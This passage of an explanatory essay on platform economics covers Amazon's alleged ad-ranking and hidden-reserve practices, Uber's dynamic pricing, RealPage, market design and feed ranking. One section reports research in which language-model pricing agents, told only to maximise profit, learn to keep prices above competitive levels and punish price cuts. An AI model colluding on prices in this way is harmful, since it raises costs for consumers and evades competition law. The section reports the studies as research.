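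*Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos's urging* (Ivanova, 2023) reports the FTC's allegation that Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told executives at a key meeting to "accept more defects" so that Amazon could show more advertisements. The FTC also quotes senior executives as agreeing that advertisements were so profitable, even at higher defect rates, that "we'd be crazy not to" show more of them. Digiday reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon's engineers found a "small, statistically detectable short-term decline" in the number of customers who bought something when advertisements were prominent.

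Invented figures show how Amazon can profit despite such a decline. If a good organic product fills a given place in the results, 50 of every 1,000 searches lead to a purchase, and Amazon earns $3 on each. If a defect fills that place, 48 lead to a purchase, so Amazon loses $6 on sales. But the defect also draws 30 ad clicks at $1 each, which leaves Amazon $24 ahead. Maximizing Amazon's revenue therefore means showing the defect. That objective gives no weight to the two shoppers who left without buying, the others who had to scroll further, or the seller whose product moved down.

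A short experiment would also miss any customers who gradually leave over the following years. O'Reilly and colleagues quote the journalist Brad Stone's account, in which Bezos warned against alienating customers with too many advertisements but judged that the long-term damage would have to be implausibly large to outweigh the windfall.

Amazon's spokesperson told Ivanova that the FTC's account was "grossly misleading and taken out of context", and that customer feedback was consistently positive. Responding to the suit in general, Amazon said that the practices at issue had brought shoppers more choice, lower prices and faster delivery. No trial has yet tested the allegation. NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again* reported around the start of September 2026 that the case, which 17 states have joined, was due for trial early in 2027.

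### The 2026 case over hidden reserve prices

In the second lawsuit, filed on 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states accuse Amazon of deceiving advertisers about how its auctions set prices. *FTC Sues Amazon Over Alleged $20 Billion Advertising Surcharge Scheme* (Osmundson, 2026) reports the FTC's estimate that Amazon overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion. The Next Web's *Nobody can predict Amazon’s ad reserve prices, including Amazon* reports that regulators say 1.2 million advertisers were affected, and dates the extra costs from 2019.

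Amazon ranks advertisements by a combination of bid and relevance. It does not publish the formula, but a common textbook version multiplies the bid by the chance of a click. Under that version, a $2 bid with a 2% chance of a click scores 0.04, and a $1 bid with a 5% chance scores 0.05, so the lower bid wins. In a generalised second-price auction, the standard design for search advertising, the winner pays just enough to keep its place. In this example the winner pays 81 cents, because a bid of 80 cents would only tie.

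Amazon says it adds two kinds of reserve. The hard reserve is an ordinary minimum that a bid must clear to enter the auction, and it helps cover Amazon's costs. The soft reserve is Amazon's estimate of what the place is worth at that moment. An advertiser whose winning bid is above the soft reserve pays the soft reserve. A bid below the soft reserve can still win, but the advertiser then pays its full bid. The winner in the example pays 95 cents if the soft reserve is 95 cents, and its full bid of $1 if the soft reserve is $1.40.

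Unlike the reserve in the table, the soft reserve never leaves a place unsold, so total surplus stays at 0.667 and only the split between the platform and advertisers changes. If both advertisers bid their true values, a soft reserve of about 0.894 makes winners pay their own bid 80% of the time. The platform's revenue then rises from 0.333 to 0.656, and advertisers keep 0.010.

This works only while advertisers believe they are in a second-price auction. If they know that winners always pay their own bid, they bid less than the place is worth to them, which is called bid shading. With two such advertisers, each does best by bidding half of what the place is worth to them, and average revenue returns to 0.333. In this simple model, all the extra revenue comes from the advertisers' mistaken belief, which is why the lawsuit depends on what Amazon told them.

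The FTC alleges that Amazon told advertisers for years that auction winners pay one cent more than the next-highest bidder. It quotes an internal document that described the soft reserve as an "invented auction participant", and notes from a 2024 discussion between senior executives that described a "clever non-transparent way to charge first price". Advertisers on Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest advertising format, paid their full bid 4% of the time in autumn 2020, 70% in 2022, between 52% and 64% in autumn 2023, and 79.1% in 2024, according to figures from the complaint reported by the trade publication PPC Land.

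PPC Land also describes a February 2024 exchange in which the head of an advertiser asked Amazon's head of advertising whether a $5 bid would cost him $5 if competitors bid between $1.50 and $2. He was told that the price generally depended on the next-lowest bid, and was given an example in which a $2 bid cost $1.01. He wrote back that he had now bid $5 on every keyword.

Advertisers had little chance of checking, because Amazon shows them neither the runner-up's bid nor the price of each click. The FTC alleges that Amazon raised the surcharges most around busy shopping days, when advertisers would blame demand. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon's auction team removed a limit on the surcharges in December 2021, and prices jumped over the next five days. More than twenty agencies and advertisers complained, and Amazon drafted a reply for its account managers that attributed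 the change to seasonal shopping.

A less redacted version of the complaint followed in the autumn. Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reports the FTC's allegation that Amazon manipulated auction results to meet corporate financial targets. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* describes alleged secret price increases of as much as 250%, intended to raise revenue by $87 million worldwide. If the FTC is right, this would be a clear case of a company's financial goal shaping its algorithm.

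#### Amazon's figures

Amazon denies any scheme to deceive. It says that its campaign software has told advertisers since 2018 that a bid is the most they could pay, and that nobody has ever paid more. The three training courses the FTC cites had 1,849 enrolments between them over their lifetimes. Amazon also gives several measures of how advertisers have fared:

- The average cost per click on Sponsored Products search ads was flat from 2019 to 2024, after inflation.
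- The share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025.
- About 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 were not the highest bid, and the average winner ranked about 128th by bid.
- Advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 compared with an auction that ranked ads by bid alone.

PPC Land points out that the two sides use different comparisons, so the last figure and the FTC's can both be correct, as the earlier example shows.

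| Pricing rule | Winner | Price per click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank by bid alone, second price | The $2 bid | $1.01 |
| Rank by bid and relevance, second price | The $1 bid | $0.81 |
| Rank by bid and relevance, soft reserve of 95 cents | The $1 bid | $0.95 |

Amazon compares the last row with the first and finds a saving of 6 cents. The FTC compares it with the middle row and finds a surcharge of 14 cents. The middle row is the better comparison for a claim of deception because it shows the price an advertiser would expect from Amazon's explanations. Amazon could still have ranked ads by relevance without the surcharge.

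Amazon also says that average winning bids halved between 2019 and 2024 (or 2025; it gives both dates), and attributes this to relevant ads winning with lower bids. But if bids halved while the real cost per click stayed the same, the average cost per click at least doubled as a share of the average winning bid, assuming both averages cover the same ads. That fits the FTC's claim that more and more advertisers paid their full bid. Prices might have fallen without the soft reserve, so the steady cost per click is weak evidence that the reserve made no difference.

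Amazon's best argument is that advertisers set their bids by results, often with automated tools, and ignore descriptions of the auction. If so, they may have shaded their bids without being told to, which could partly explain why winning bids halved. The surcharge would then have cost them less than a calculation with fixed bids suggests. However, the FTC quotes Amazon employees who wrote that many advertisers bid far more than they were willing to pay because they assumed a second-price auction. The Next Web adds that results cannot replace disclosure if professional buyers are unable to work out the pricing rule from them.

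It is less clear that shoppers paid more. The FTC's chairman said that advertisers largely passed the costs on to consumers, but Amazon notes that the FTC's own damages model assumes they did not.

### Is the organic ranking a fair benchmark?

O'Reilly and colleagues measure rent by comparing the displayed and organic rankings. This comparison cannot detect the soft reserve in the 2026 case, because a soft reserve raises the price of an ad slot without changing which ad appears there. Their theory counts excessive prices as a form of rent, but finding them requires data from inside the auction.

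The organic ranking may also be biased. According to Digiday, the FTC alleges that Amazon "degrades search quality by stacking the deck" in favour of its own brands. If Amazon's system ranked its own mediocre lamp first, measured rent would be zero on a page without advertisements, and an advertisement that put a better lamp on top would count as a distortion.

Organic rankings can also favour established products. Amazon says its early search results held back newer products by giving too much weight to reviews and past sales. Shoppers who searched for phone-charging cables saw cables that had sold well for years, until advertising introduced them to portable chargers. Amazon gives no data on how common this is. O'Reilly and colleagues accept that advertising can help good new products, but they think most of Amazon's advertising only adds a fee. They suggest comparing a dominant platform's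 organic results with those of smaller competitors, which still have to win users by quality. Franck and Peitz's benchmark of independent advice avoids the bias in principle, but a results page doesn't show what that advice would be.

An advertisement can also be the best result because sellers know things that the ranking system does not. A seller who expects shoppers to like a new lamp can afford to bid more for each click. But bids also depend on profit margins, which is a reason not to treat willingness to pay as a measure of quality. If 10% of clicks on one lamp lead to a sale with a $4 margin, each click is worth 40 cents to its seller. If only 6% of clicks on another lamp lead to a sale with a $10 margin, each click is worth 60 cents. The second seller can outbid the first although fewer shoppers want the product. This may partly explain why the advertised products in the Amazon study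 were more expensive.

High profits are not proof of rent extraction either. O'Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, accepts the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that innovators earn unusual profits for a time, and that the prospect of these profits encourages useful inventions. He contrasts these with the profits of a company that uses its power to keep its income up after its growth slows. Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2023 seem to fit the second description, with online sales up 9% on the year before, fees from sellers up 20% and advertising revenue up 27%. But better advertising could produce the same figures. If Amazon is right that clicks now lead to more purchases, sellers would have reason to spend more on advertising.

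O'Reilly and colleagues suggest checking whether profit per user keeps rising after user growth has levelled off, with no fall in costs or matching benefit to sellers. The test is sensible, but it requires estimating a fair return, which they admit is always difficult. The organic gap and the profit test are more convincing together than either alone.

### A relevance rule for advertisements

A platform can remove the rent that comes from misplacing products by showing an advertisement only if it is at least as relevant as the organic result it displaces. The platform would score every product with one relevance model that ignores payment. The score might be the chance, out of 100, that a shopper who sees the product will buy and keep it. If the organic results score 30, 28, 27, 20 and 12, the seller of the last product could not buy first place at any price.

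Taken literally, the rule leaves the platform almost nothing to sell. The organic ranking already puts the highest-scoring product first, so unless there is a tie, no other product qualifies for that place. If the scores are accurate, this is the right outcome, because no payment could improve the page for shoppers. But the scores are not always accurate, and a platform that depends on advertising would probably not accept this outcome.

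Two changes would make the rule more practical. The first is a tolerance that lets an advertisement score, for example, up to 3 points less than the result it displaces. The product with 27 could then buy first place, but the one with 20 could not. Shoppers would lose at most 3 good purchases per 100 views of that place, and anyone with the scores could check that the platform had kept to the limit. The comparison has to cover every place on the page, because an advertisement at the top pushes all the other results down.

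The second is a trial for new products, whose scores are based on little data. A seller could pay for 2,000 showings of a new lamp, and the platform would then apply the ordinary rule to the score the lamp earned. This would keep the benefit Amazon describes for portable chargers but stop sellers from buying prominence indefinitely for a product that shoppers have had the chance to reject.

The rule's main weakness is that the platform computes the scores. It could give advertisers generous scores, or let the organic results get worse so that more ads qualify. A holdout experiment would help catch this. The platform would show a small random group of shoppers pages without ads for a long period, and compare their purchases, returns and later visits with everyone else's. Even accurate scores would not stop fraud, since a scam ad can match a search perfectly. Meta's handling of suspected scam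 ads shows that platforms need other limits too.

O'Reilly and colleagues propose simpler rules. Regulators could reserve some of the most prominent places for organic results, require a product's organic listing to come before an advertisement for it, and require an exact match for a brand search to come first. These rules are easier to check than a relevance score, but they would still allow irrelevant advertisements in unreserved places. O'Reilly and colleagues also expect platforms to find ways around such rules, and warn that overly detailed ones could block useful innovations. They consider regular disclosure of platforms' operating metrics more fundamental than these rules.

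Rules about relevance would not limit what the winner pays. If a platform announced its reserve prices and pricing formula before the auction, advertisers could adjust their bids, and a hidden surcharge like the one the FTC alleges would lose most of its effect. But an announced reserve can still extract rent, as the reserve of 0.5 does in the two-bidder example. To maximise the total gain, the reserve should cover only the cost of showing the advertisement, including any loss to shoppers from the result it displaces. If that cost is 0.2, a reserve of 0.2 excludes only advertisers who would gain less than the cost, whereas a reserve of 0.5 also excludes those who would gain between 0.2 and 0.5.

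## Setting prices and matching buyers with sellers

Ride-hailing platforms set two prices for every trip, the fare the passenger pays and the amount the driver receives. In Britain, Uber used to base the fare on time and distance and keep a fixed share of it, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and it seems to have done the same in the rest of the country by that summer. Software now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. The take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, therefore changes from trip to trip.

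### What changed for Uber's British drivers

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares drivers' work before and after the change, using Uber's records of 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers, at the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers and uses data protection law to obtain drivers' records from Uber.

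Hourly pay depends on what counts as an hour of work. Uber pays drivers only for the time they spend on a trip or driving to a pickup. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that the time drivers spend waiting for a request also counts as work. The table adjusts for inflation but does not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs.

| Average hourly pay | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
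| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The first row divided by the second suggests that paid time fell from about 60% of working time to 53%. On these averages, longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Binns and colleagues found that waiting time had risen by more than an hour a week since 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

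Waiting drivers cost Uber very little, and they help passengers get a car quickly. Suppose one more waiting driver is worth £4 an hour to Uber in faster pickups, and the driver's time is worth £12 an hour. The driver may still log in, because they will get some trips that would otherwise have gone to other drivers. An objective that counts only Uber's profit favours adding this driver, even though society loses £8 an hour.

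The mean take rate stayed at 25%, which supports Uber's claim that its cut has been stable. But the median rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. Uber also tended to take a larger share of expensive trips, so its income could rise while the mean take rate stayed the same. Suppose a driver makes one £10 trip and one £30 trip. If Uber takes 25% of each, it keeps £10 in total. If it takes 10% of the cheap trip and 40% of the expensive one, the mean take rate is still 25%, but Uber keeps £13.

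Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's revenue after driver pay rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips. The first figure covers January 2020 to February 2022 and the second covers March 2023 to October 2024, so the pandemic and high inflation may explain part of the rise.

Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Pay also became harder to predict from earlier patterns, but models that the researchers trained on the new data predicted it well, so drivers may gradually learn the new system.

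The drivers in the study were volunteers from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people who ask a campaigning organisation for help may have had more problems than most. The study also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers, which matters because much of the fall in pay came from waiting. Some drivers who helped design the study blamed an influx of new recruits, which could have lengthened waits under the old prices too. But the varying take rates are a direct result of the new system.

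Uber said it did not recognise the figures. In a statement in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), the company said its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before. It also said that a weekly summary shows drivers how much Uber received. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if more people drive or they work longer hours, and a weekly summary doesn't show how Uber split each fare. Worker Info Exchange's estimate that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year is weaker evidence than the study because it relies on a global rise in Uber's commission.

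### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Competition normally limits what sellers can charge. But pricing algorithms designed only to maximise profit can learn to keep prices high, even if the sellers never agree to do so. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using simulated markets in which two firms sold similar products. Each firm set its prices using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

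A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a particular price, given the prices both firms charged in the last round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. After each round it updates one entry:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

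Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. In the experiment the researchers examined most closely, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

This can discourage price cuts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program's estimates for keeping its price high and for cutting it are both 100. If it keeps the price high, it earns 6 and the best estimate for the next round is 110, so its estimate for keeping the price high rises to 101.6. If it cuts the price, it earns 8, but the rival tends to respond with a cut too, so the best estimate for the next round is only 80 and the estimate for cutting falls to 97.6. The program learns to avoid the cut, even though cutting earns more in a single round.

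Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0%, what two firms would earn if they competed in a single round, to 100%, what a monopolist controlling both would earn. The programs reached 70% to 90%. When one firm cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily charging less, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The effect was smaller with three or four firms, but still substantial.

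High prices might simply mean that the programs had learned badly. To check this, the researchers lowered δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, so that the threat of punishment mattered less. With δ at 0.35, profits fell to 16% on the scale, and the coarse set of prices could account for up to about 12 of those 16 points. So the programs could learn to compete when competing was the best strategy.

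Q-learning is slow, however. At typical settings the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Prices did begin to rise much earlier.

Language models remove this obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also software. Prices still rose above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

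Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions had a large effect on prices. One set of instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while another pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were high under both but much higher under the first, with profits close to the monopoly level. Models with the first instructions also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether what a model wrote affected its prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices.

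Real competitors differ more than two copies of one model do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these differences matter, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on competitors' past prices | 7% |
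| One patient model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences between sellers mostly weakened the effect, except for differences in model size. A larger and a smaller model still kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the smaller one following the larger one's pricing. Having more sellers also weakened the effect, but only when there were four or more.

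The way a firm sets up its pricing software also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language models that set a price every round and saw the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. But when the models saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plans from time to time, prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who read only the models' instructions would miss this difference.

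These are all simulations, and their results differ on how often high prices would emerge in practice. Keppo and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets, a study by Assad and colleagues in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. Despite the uncertainty, the legal problem is clear, because competition law typically targets agreements between firms, and here each firm has only set its own software to maximise profit.

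### When competitors share pricing software

Competitors can also raise prices together by using the same software supplier. Suppose two landlords each let 100 flats at $1,000 a month. If one landlord alone raises the rent to $1,050, it loses ten tenants to the other, and its income falls from $100,000 to $94,500. If both raise the rent, tenants have fewer alternatives, so each landlord might lose only two and its income would rise to $102,900. Software that advises both landlords can recommend that they each make the increase.

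RealPage is the largest supplier of rent-setting software for American apartment buildings. In 2022, ProPublica reported legal experts' concerns that the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and used it to recommend rents. The department also alleged that rules in the software tended to push rents above the competitive level.

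The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. If the software limits how far rents can fall, it must limit increases equally. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The company faces no financial penalty, according to Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025), and WSOC-TV reports that it did not have to admit wrongdoing.

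Renters did receive money from a separate case. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that, according to a filing of 15 October, a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of their class action. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Some litigation continues, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has asked the court in North Carolina to let their claims against RealPage proceed.

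The federal settlement changes the data and some of the rules in RealPage's software but not its objective, so landlords can still use it to maximise their revenue. Keppo and colleagues see their results on unequal data as support for the government's theory that shared information helps firms coordinate. The comparison is loose, though, because their experiment took data away from only one seller, while the settlement restricts data for every landlord. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the models kept prices high when the only information they had about competitors was the prices those competitors charged. Landlords often advertise rents publicly, so removing confidential data might not prevent this kind of learned collusion.

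### One ride market under three objectives

A simple ride market shows how much the choice of objective matters. Suppose that passengers want 100 − f trips an hour when the fare is £f, and drivers supply w trips an hour when they are paid £w per trip. At a fare of £60 and pay of £40, passengers want 40 trips an hour and drivers supply 40. The platform has a fixed cost of £800 an hour.

To arrange Q trips, the platform must set the fare at 100 − Q and pay at Q. It keeps the difference, 100 − 2Q, on each trip. Passengers who would have paid more than the fare gain Q²/2 in total, and drivers who would have accepted less than the pay gain the same. This gives:

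Platform's profit = (100 − 2Q)Q − 800

Total surplus = 100Q − Q² − 800

Profit is highest at 25 trips and total surplus at 50. But at 50 trips the fare equals the pay, so the platform has no income to cover its costs. A third objective is to maximise total surplus while requiring the platform to break even. It breaks even at 10 or 40 trips, and 40 gives the larger surplus.

| Objective | Trips | Fare | Pay | Passengers' gain | Drivers' gain | Platform's profit | Total surplus |
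| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum profit | 25 | £75 | £25 | £312.50 | £312.50 | £450 | £1,075 |
| Maximum surplus | 50 | £50 | £50 | £1,250 | £1,250 | −£800 | £1,700 |
| Maximum surplus while breaking even | 40 | £60 | £40 | £800 | £800 | £0 | £1,600 |

Moving from the break-even to the profit-maximising prices costs passengers and drivers a total of £975, but the platform gains only £450. The other £525 is lost because 15 trips no longer take place, even though passengers valued each at more than a driver would have accepted.

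A city could instead subsidise the platform to bring the fare below £60. The first £1 of subsidy would raise passengers' and drivers' gains by about £1.33. Raising that £1 through taxes would discourage some useful activity, so the subsidy is worthwhile only if that loss is less than about 33p.

The break-even platform's take rate is one-third, higher than the 29% median in the Uber study. A take rate alone therefore does not show whether a platform is extracting rent. That depends on the platform's costs, which outsiders usually can't see.

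This market is too small for competition between two such platforms to bring prices down. Even at the profit-maximising prices, fares exceed drivers' pay by only £1,250 in total, less than the £1,600 in fixed costs that two platforms would have. In a larger market, competition could achieve much of what a break-even rule does.

### Giving some people's gains more weight

Total surplus counts a pound as equally valuable whoever gets it. This can be a problem when one side of a market is poorer. A driver who urgently needs money may accept low pay, and the calculation then puts a low value on that driver's time. In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) study how to design prices when a planner cares how much each person needs money but cannot observe it.

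The planner uses welfare weights, as the auction designer did for advertisers' gain. If one side of the market is poorer on average, the best design can widen the gap between the price buyers pay and the price sellers receive. The planner shares the extra money equally among people on the poorer side, whether or not they trade.

Suppose a pound for drivers in the ride market counts three times as much as a pound for passengers. The best design that covers the platform's costs then has a fare of £62.50 and pay of £37.50. This results in 37.5 trips an hour and leaves £137.50 to share among all potential drivers. Compared with the break-even prices, drivers gain about £41 in total and passengers lose about £97. The change is worthwhile because the drivers' gain counts as £122 when multiplied by three. At any weight from one to two, the break-even prices would still be best.

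This design helps drivers as a group by paying them less for each trip. Raising pay directly can reduce their total gain. If the platform raised pay to £43, it would need a fare of £68 to break even, and passengers would take only 32 trips, while 43 drivers would be willing to work. If the platform assigned trips at random, drivers' total gain would fall from £800 to £688, and the drivers willing to work for the least would lose most.

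Rationing of this kind can still be useful in other markets. Dworczak and colleagues find that price controls may be the best design when inequality within one side of the market is high and people's choices reveal who is poorer. In the working version, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018) explain why this is more promising for sellers than for buyers. People willing to sell cheaply are more likely to need money, so a higher price with rationing can reach them. Buyers tend to need money less, so a low price may mostly help those who are better off.

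Paying everyone on one side of the market, such as every registered driver, will also lead people to register just to collect the money. The working version suggests limiting payments to a group that outsiders cannot easily join, or giving the money to an organisation that helps the intended group.

Many economists would leave redistribution to the tax system. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) sets out the classic argument, a theorem by Atkinson and Stiglitz. If people differ only in their ability to earn, and their preferences meet a technical condition, income tax alone can achieve the best outcome for any set of welfare weights, so changing prices in individual markets would add nothing. Dworczak and colleagues argue for redistributing through markets when the tax system falls short, for instance because of political constraints, but they do not claim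 that markets are a better tool than income tax. A ride-hailing company cannot set income tax, but it also knows little about its drivers' and passengers' finances.

### A market that maximises transplants

Kidney exchange is a working market with a non-profit objective. Many patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend willing to donate one, but the two are medically incompatible. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. National schemes collect data on many pairs and use software to find the best set of swaps. Nobody pays for a kidney in these schemes. Iran has the only legal marketplace for kidneys, according to Dworczak and colleagues, and it sets a minimum price, partly to protect donors, who tend to be poor.

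The software's objective still needs careful design. Suppose pair B could swap with pair A or pair C, and pair C could also swap with pair D. Doctors give the B–C swap 10 points for medical quality, and the A–B and C–D swaps 4 points each. An algorithm that maximises total points would choose only the B–C swap, which allows two transplants, while one that maximises the number of transplants would choose the other two swaps, which allow four.

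The British scheme handled this by ranking its goals, as Manlove and O'Malley (2012), who developed its matching software, describe in *Paired and Altruistic Kidney Donation in the UK*. The software first favoured two-way swaps, along with three-way exchanges that contained a two-way swap to fall back on if one pair dropped out. It then maximised the number of transplants. Finally, it used points for factors such as tissue match and the difficulty of finding a donor to choose between otherwise equal solutions. This order puts reliability ahead of the number of transplants planned, because a late medical problem can stop an entire exchange.

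Participants still have their own incentives, even when a scheme has a good objective. A hospital with two patient-donor pairs who can swap with each other may arrange that swap itself. If each pair could instead have swapped with a pair elsewhere, the national scheme could have arranged four transplants rather than two. Schemes therefore have to give hospitals a reason to register their easy cases as well as their difficult ones.

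Kidney exchange also has the unusual advantage that almost everyone agrees more successful transplants are better. In a ride market, people can agree on the number of trips and still disagree about how to divide the money.

### Learning a rule from votes

One way to handle such disagreements is to let people experience different rules and vote on them. Koster and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Groups of four people played an online game in which one player usually started with more money than the others. Each player chose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

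Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 4 each and contribute all 4. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three familiar rules divide the 27.2 coins very differently.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to the share of one's own money contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

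The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes. They first built simulated players that imitated how people had contributed and voted in earlier games, and the system adjusted its rule to win their votes. New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a competing rule, and voted between them. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules in the table. It resembled the third rule, but gave very little to players who contributed less than about half of their money.

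The system therefore found a popular compromise between reducing inequality and discouraging people from living off others' contributions. Nobody had to choose welfare weights in advance, but the weights now depend on the voting system. In the game, three poorer players can outvote one richer player. On a ride-hailing platform, passengers far outnumber drivers, so a simple majority could favour low fares at the drivers' expense. The game also records exactly how much each player had and gave, whereas a platform can't easily measure how much effort a driver puts in or what else they could have earned.

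### Costs, incentives and disputed weights

A platform that only has to break even has little reason to control its costs. Suppose waste raises the ride platform's fixed cost from £800 to £1,050. The platform can still break even with a fare of £65, pay of £35 and 35 trips. Total surplus falls from £1,600 to £1,225, so £250 of waste costs passengers and drivers £375. A profit-maximising platform would lose the full £250 itself, so it has a strong reason to avoid the waste.

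A regulator would also have trouble finding out the true cost. If the platform spends £800 but reports £1,050, the regulator will approve the same fare of £65 and pay of £35, and the platform will make a hidden profit of £250. Fixing the fare and pay for several years, as regulators have done with utility prices, would restore some of the incentive to cut costs, because the platform could keep what it saved until the next review. But the regulator would still have to choose the initial prices, and the platform could save money by letting the service get worse.

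Drivers' costs are uncertain too. The £19.06 an hour in the Oxford study is before vehicle costs, which differ between someone who owns an old car outright and someone who rents a new one. The platform's records contain trips and payments, but including drivers' welfare in the objective would require data on what drivers have left after expenses.

Even with perfect information about costs, people would disagree about the weights, and someone would need the authority to choose them. A city that values a pound for drivers at 1.5 times a pound for passengers would keep the fare at £60, while one that values it at three times as much would choose £62.50. Another city might decide that the passengers are poorer, because many are cleaners travelling home from night shifts, and give their gains three times the weight of drivers' gains. Because supply and demand are symmetrical in this example, the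 best fare would again be £62.50 and the best pay £37.50, but the £137.50 left over would go to passengers instead of drivers.

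## Measuring what users value on reflection

Weighing one group's gain against another's requires measuring both. In a ride market, prices give a rough measure, because a passenger who pays £60 for a trip presumably values it at £60 or more. A feed is free, and engagement is a poor substitute for a price when people scroll on impulse. A platform can better measure what people value on reflection by asking them whether an item was worth their time.

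Many platforms already survey their users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which said they used surveys about individual items.

### From a survey to a ranking term

The platform asks users one question, such as "Was this worth your time?", about a small random share of views. It trains a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any item. Engineers then add the prediction to the value model with its own weight. YouTube, for example, asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and predicts the ratings that everyone else would give. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions against them.

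TikTok's engineers have published the general form of their formula. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give it as:

Score = other scores + sum of (weight × predicted probability of a survey answer)

The other scores come from predictions of actions such as likes and follows. In the earlier two-post example, with a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, the provocative post scored 1.05 and the practical guide 0.28. Suppose a survey model predicts a 0.3 chance that the user would call the provocative post worth their time, and a 0.8 chance for the guide. With a weight of w on that answer, the scores become:

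- Provocative post: 1.05 + 0.3w
- Practical guide: 0.28 + 0.8w

The guide ranks first once 0.5w exceeds 0.77, or when the weight is above 1.54. At a weight of 2, the guide leads 1.88 to 1.65. A "yes" then counts for only a fifth as much as a reply, but it still changes the order because users are far more likely to say yes than to reply.

Real predictions are rarely this decisive. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers. Suppose users say yes to half of all items and the model is well calibrated, so that 60% of the items it scores at 0.6 get a yes. A correlation of 0.2 then implies that the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the guide scores 0.6 and the provocative post 0.4, the guide needs a weight above 3.85 to rank first. With predictions this weak, engagement determines most of the ranking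 unless the platform raises the weight that far, and it would then be valuing a "yes" at more than it originally thought right.

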